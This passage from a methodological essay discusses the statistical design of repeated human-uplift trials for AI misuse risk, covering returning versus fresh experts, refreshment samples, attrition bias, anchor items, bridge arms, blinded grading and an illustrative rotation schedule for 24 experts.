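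The gain from overlap depends heavily on the correlation, which organisers have to guess until they have data from people who have taken part twice. Cantwell considers 0.8 realistic for whether someone is employed and 0.5 for whether someone is unemployed, but says it may be 0.2 or even zero for other questions. With a correlation of 0.2, a fixed panel would reduce the standard error only from 0.82 to 0.73, and a practice effect of 0.37 failures would cancel the advantage. Larger trials also have less to gain from overlap. With 48 experts per round and a correlation of 0.6, the practice effect needed to cancel the advantage falls to 0.32 failures.

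If the organiser wants an average over several rounds rather than the change between them, overlap makes the estimate less precise, because returning experts add less new information than fresh ones. The standard error of a two-round average would be 0.41 failures with fresh experts and 0.52 with a fixed panel.

These figures are for the average score of people who have a model. For a change in *uplift*, overlap helps only if returning experts stay in the same arm. An unusually good biologist who has the model in both rounds raises measured uplift in both, so her talent cancels out of the change. If she has the model in the first round and is a control participant in the second, she raises measured uplift in the first and lowers it in the second. When the organiser reassigns everyone at random each round, about half of the returning experts switch arms, and on average the benefit of overlap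 disappears.

With 12 people in each arm, the change in uplift between rounds has a standard error of 1.15 failures if nobody returns from the previous round, or if people return but are randomly reassigned to arms. If returning participants stay in the same arm, the standard error falls to 0.97 when half of the participants return and 0.73 when all of them do. But then only one arm accumulates experience with AI, so it becomes more important to cap the number of rounds.

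Survey statisticians get more precision from the same people through *composite estimation*, which combines the current average with earlier averages and the changes among people who stayed. With half overlap, this would reduce the standard error from 0.68 to about 0.63, by Cantwell's formulas. However, it gives more weight to returning experts, so 80 per cent of the practice effect would enter the average score instead of 50 per cent. McIllece reports in *Optimizing the Current Population Survey Composite Estimator* that the unemployment survey's estimates similarly have a persistent bias in exchange for less noise. A misuse panel would gain too little precision to justify the added bias, especially if the company compares the average with a fixed limit.

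### What a refreshment sample can identify

The first refreshment samples were meant to replace people who had dropped out. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that substitutes tend to resemble those who respond, so adding them restores the number of participants without removing the bias caused by dropout. If a virologist leaves because she dislikes working with a chatbot, the colleague who agrees to replace her probably doesn't mind it.

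Refreshment samples are more useful as evidence about the people who left. The main result comes from *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998; final version in *Econometrica*, 2001). An invented example with 200 participants and a pass-or-fail task illustrates the result.

| Round 1, then round 2 | If everyone had returned | Those who did return |
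|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 80 | 64 |
| Pass, fail | 20 | 8 |
| Fail, pass | 40 | 24 |
| Fail, fail | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 114 |

The organiser sees only the right-hand column, and knows that 100 of the original 200 passed in round 1. Of those who returned, 77 per cent passed in round 2. She can improve this estimate by weighting the returners by their first result, since those who failed were less likely to return. That gives 73 per cent, which would be correct if departures depended only on the first result. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*.

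Testing the assumption requires other data, such as a refreshment sample, whose fresh participants show what the whole group would have scored (60 per cent in this example). The gap between 73 and 60 per cent means that people who would have failed in round 2 were more likely to stay away, perhaps because they had already tried the new model and couldn't get it to work. Franguridi and Kapteyn (2026) turn this comparison into a formal statistical test in *Testing selection on observables in parametric models with refreshment samples*.

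Hirano and colleagues showed that, with an additional assumption, researchers can also reconstruct the whole middle column, including how many people improved and how many got worse. The assumption is needed because there are eight unknown proportions, one for each combination of two pass-or-fail results and staying or leaving. As Deng and colleagues explain, the panel and the refreshment sample together supply only seven equations.

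The missing equation comes from an assumption called *additive nonignorability*. The chance of returning may depend on both results, but their effects must not interact. In the example, failing in round 1 cuts the chance of returning by a quarter and failing in round 2 halves it, and each effect is the same regardless of the other result.

Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, do the reconstruction with a simple procedure:

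1. Start with the table of people who returned.
2. Scale the numbers so that the round 1 totals match those of the original panel, 100 passes and 100 failures.
3. Scale them again so that the round 2 totals match the refreshment sample, 120 passes and 80 failures.
4. Repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, the procedure ends with exactly 80, 20, 40 and 60. It works less well if people leave because their performance dropped, as when experts did very well with the spring model and badly with its successor. The two results then interact, and Deng and colleagues warn that the method won't fully remove the bias.

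Practice is a bigger obstacle for misuse trials. The method uses the refreshment sample to estimate what the original members would have scored in round 2, which works only if taking part in round 1 hasn't changed them. Even if the missing-at-random assumption were correct, the gap between 73 and 60 could equally come from practice among those who returned. One refreshment sample therefore can't both correct for departures and measure practice. Correcting for departures requires assuming there is no practice effect, and measuring practice requires an assumption about departures, as in the Dutch study of campylobacter.

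The method also needs far more people than a misuse trial has. Deng and colleagues tested it on 500 simulated studies with 10,000 original members each. For one second-round parameter, the method's 95 per cent interval contained the true value in 98 per cent of the simulations, while the interval calculated by assuming that data were missing at random never contained it. With a dozen virologists, most cells in the table of results would hold a one or a zero. A small panel can still use a refreshment sample for the simpler comparison of average scores.

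### Measuring the bias from returning experts

To find out whether returning experts distort uplift, the organiser includes both returning and fresh experts in one round. She randomises the two groups separately and gives the model to half of each. She then calculates uplift for each group and subtracts one from the other.

With 24 experts, each of the four cells has six people. If scores again have a standard deviation of 2 failures, the standard error is 0.82 for the overall uplift and 1.63 for the difference between the two uplifts. The true difference would have to be about 4.6 failures for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The biologists who used Mythos Preview made only 4.3 failures on average, so one round this small can't settle whether the two uplifts differ.

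Pooling several rounds makes the estimate more precise. The organiser calculates the difference within each round, where all the experts face the same model and task, and then averages the differences, which keeps improvements in the models out of the estimate. If the rounds are independent, the standard error falls to 0.82 after four rounds and 0.54 after nine. It falls faster if returning experts stay in the same arm, because each then counts once as a newcomer and once as a returner, so her lasting ability cancels out.

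Even so, a company would need more than 50 independent rounds of 24 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 failures. Several companies could reach that number sooner by combining their results, after expressing them in standard deviations because their tasks and rubrics differ. But the longer the pooling takes, the more likely the bias is to have changed. Pooling can realistically rule out only a very large distortion within a year or two, so organisers will have to prevent smaller ones through trial design.

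A comparison limited to people who have the model is more precise. If all 24 had it, 12 fresh and 12 returning, the standard error would be 0.82 in a single round. This design would not measure uplift, but it might be enough for a company that applies a fixed limit to the average number of failures in its AI arm.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of practice from differences between the experts who return and those who don't. As in the Solomon design, the organiser can address this by recruiting everyone at the start and randomly assigning the round in which each person begins.

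### New tasks and a bridge to the previous model

If returning experts get a new version of the task, the organiser needs to know whether it is harder than the old one. Test publishers check this by including the same questions, called *anchor items*, in every version. In a virology exercise with 18 critical-failure gates, six could cover steps shared by every version. If each round has fresh control participants, and the second group does as well as the first on those six gates but worse on the other twelve, the new version is probably harder.

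Returning experts shouldn't count in this check because they have already seen the anchor items. With few fresh controls, the check will be rough. An organiser could supplement it by having one unchanged AI model write several protocols for both versions, although what is hard for a model may be easy for a biologist. Some practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested scoring parts of a task separately, which anchor items would require anyway.

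A bridge arm, which uses the previous model, helps separate the new model's effect from other changes. Suppose biologists fail 6 times with the old model in the spring, then 5 times with the old model and 4 times with the new one in the autumn. The new model accounts for one of the two fewer failures, and practice, better search engines or an easier task accounts for the other. Comparing the spring result with the new model's autumn result would credit the new model with both.

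Each expert assigned to a bridge arm leaves one fewer to test the new model. Errors also accumulate when an organiser links several models in a chain. With 12 people in each arm, one link has a standard error of 0.82 failures, and four links together have 1.63. An organiser tracking long-term progress should therefore occasionally retest a much older model.

The old model also has to be unchanged. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study had planned a cybersecurity experiment around a public model that could run code, but later found that it refused much more often. Practitioners therefore want developers to guarantee access to fixed versions. A company testing its own models can keep a copy.

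Experts who used the old model in the last trial know its weaknesses, which would give it an unfair advantage over the new one. The experts in the bridge arm, which uses the old model, should have the same mix of past experience as those in the arm with the new model, and preferably none of them should have used either model.

### Keeping former AI users out of the control arm

Experts retain what they learned from an earlier model, so those who have recently been in the AI arm shouldn't become controls. But if the only rule is that former AI users must stay in the AI arm, that arm fills with returning experts while the control arm fills with newcomers, and the two are no longer comparable.

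The organiser has two ways to stop participants from carrying a model's advice into the control arm. She can keep everyone in the arm they were first randomly assigned to, which preserves the original randomisation as long as people don't drop out. Or she can randomise former AI users between the new model and the bridge arm and analyse them separately from everyone else.

"Recently" has no obvious limit, so where the supply of experts allows, the ban should be permanent for related tasks.

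### Graders, records and pay

Graders shouldn't know which experts have taken part before, because they may expect better work from them. Removing names won't always be enough, since a returning expert may refer to an earlier exercise or set out her protocol in a recognisable way. Someone other than the graders should therefore check the submissions first and put them into a common format.

The organiser needs a log of each expert's history to apply any of these rules. For every round she served, it should record her arm, the model and task version, and whether she saw her results. It should also list trials she did for other organisations and invitations she declined. Declined invitations are easy to forget, but without them nobody can tell later whether the panel lost a particular kind of expert.

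Part of the log belongs in the published results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting automated tests of AI models. Its items cover a company's graders and how it recruited people for human comparisons, but not whether those people had taken part in earlier trials. Adding the number of returning participants in each group would fill this gap. The standard recommends showing sensitive details to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

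Pay shouldn't depend on what the experts find or how highly they rate the model. An organiser can reward good work with a bonus for avoiding critical failures, as long as the terms are the same in both arms and blinded graders award it. Some interviewees in the study by Paskov and colleagues preferred incentives for following the rules over monitoring alone. Paying the full fee to control participants who stay away from chatbots would be one such incentive.

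The next invitation is also a reward, since staff may prefer to invite a red-teamer whose ratings they liked. With a fixed rotation schedule, she knows from the start when her last round will be, and her ratings can't change it.

### What new experts cost

Cantwell notes that some survey costs arise only at the first contact, such as finding a household and explaining the survey. Misuse trials have more of these costs because newcomers need vetting and training on the software. An organiser running four trials a year with 24 places each has to vet 96 people a year if everyone is new, 48 if half are, and 24 if a quarter are. A rotating panel needs a known number of newcomers each time, so the organiser can spread out the work by starting to vet them before the next model is ready.

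Organisers may run out of suitable experts. If 150 suitable virologists were willing to take part, an organiser who never reused anyone would run out in just over a year and a half, and one who replaced half the group each time would run out in about three years. Both would then have to invite people back, so a long rest is more practical than a lifetime ban, though the experts would forget only part of what they had learned.

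New recruits also increase the number of people who see hazardous material. Over six rounds with 12 places each, 72 people see it if every round uses new experts, 42 if half the panel is replaced each time, and 12 if the panel is fixed. Most experts are presumably trustworthy, but one person is enough to cause a leak, and the organiser can't make people forget what they have learned. An annual cap on new participants may therefore be reasonable for the most dangerous tasks, even if it leaves the results more open to practice effects. Limiting numbers matters much less when the tasks are harmless stand-ins.

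New groups also differ in skill. If individual failure counts have a standard deviation of 2, the averages of two groups of six from the same pool will typically differ by about one failure by chance. A short, harmless exercise without AI before assignment would let the organiser spread stronger and weaker people across the arms, and would give everyone the same small amount of practice.

### An illustrative schedule for 24 experts

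The following illustrative schedule covers three rounds, each with a new model. The organiser recruits and vets 24 experts at the start and randomly assigns them to four cohorts of six. Each expert sees the hazardous task only when their cohort begins.

| Cohort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 with model 1, 3 controls | Rest | 3 with model 3, 3 with model 2 |
| B | 3 with model 1, 3 controls | Same arms, now with model 2 | Finished |
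| C | Waiting | 3 with model 2, 3 controls | Same arms, now with model 3 |
| D | Waiting | Waiting | 3 with model 3, 3 controls |

No expert serves more than twice, and no one who has used a model becomes a control. Each round uses a new version of the task, with six of the 18 gates as anchor items. Excluding cohort A's second session, each arm has three new and three returning experts in both rounds 2 and 3, so a constant practice effect cancels out of the change between those rounds. It doesn't cancel between rounds 1 and 2 because everyone is new in round 1, so the organiser should wait until round 3 before drawing conclusions about a trend.

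Cohort A links the results for models 2 and 3. Its members return after a round off and work with one of these models, neither of which they have used in the trial. The organiser compares the members who use model 2 only with those who use model 3.

If, as before, the standard deviation is 2 failures and the correlation is 0.6, uplift in each round has a standard error of 1.15 failures. The standard error is 1.37 for the change in uplift between rounds 2 and 3, compared with 1.63 if all the experts had been new. It is about 1.4 for the comparison of new and returning experts, pooled over those two rounds, and 1.63 for the bridge. These errors are all too large for the trials to detect a modest improvement in a model.

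An organiser who needs more precision could double every cohort, which would take 48 experts and reduce the standard errors by about 30 per cent. With only 24 available, she might do better to drop the control arm in one round and compare the old and new models, with 12 experts on each. That comparison would have a standard error of 0.82, half that of the bridge in the schedule, but the round would give no estimate of uplift over working without AI.
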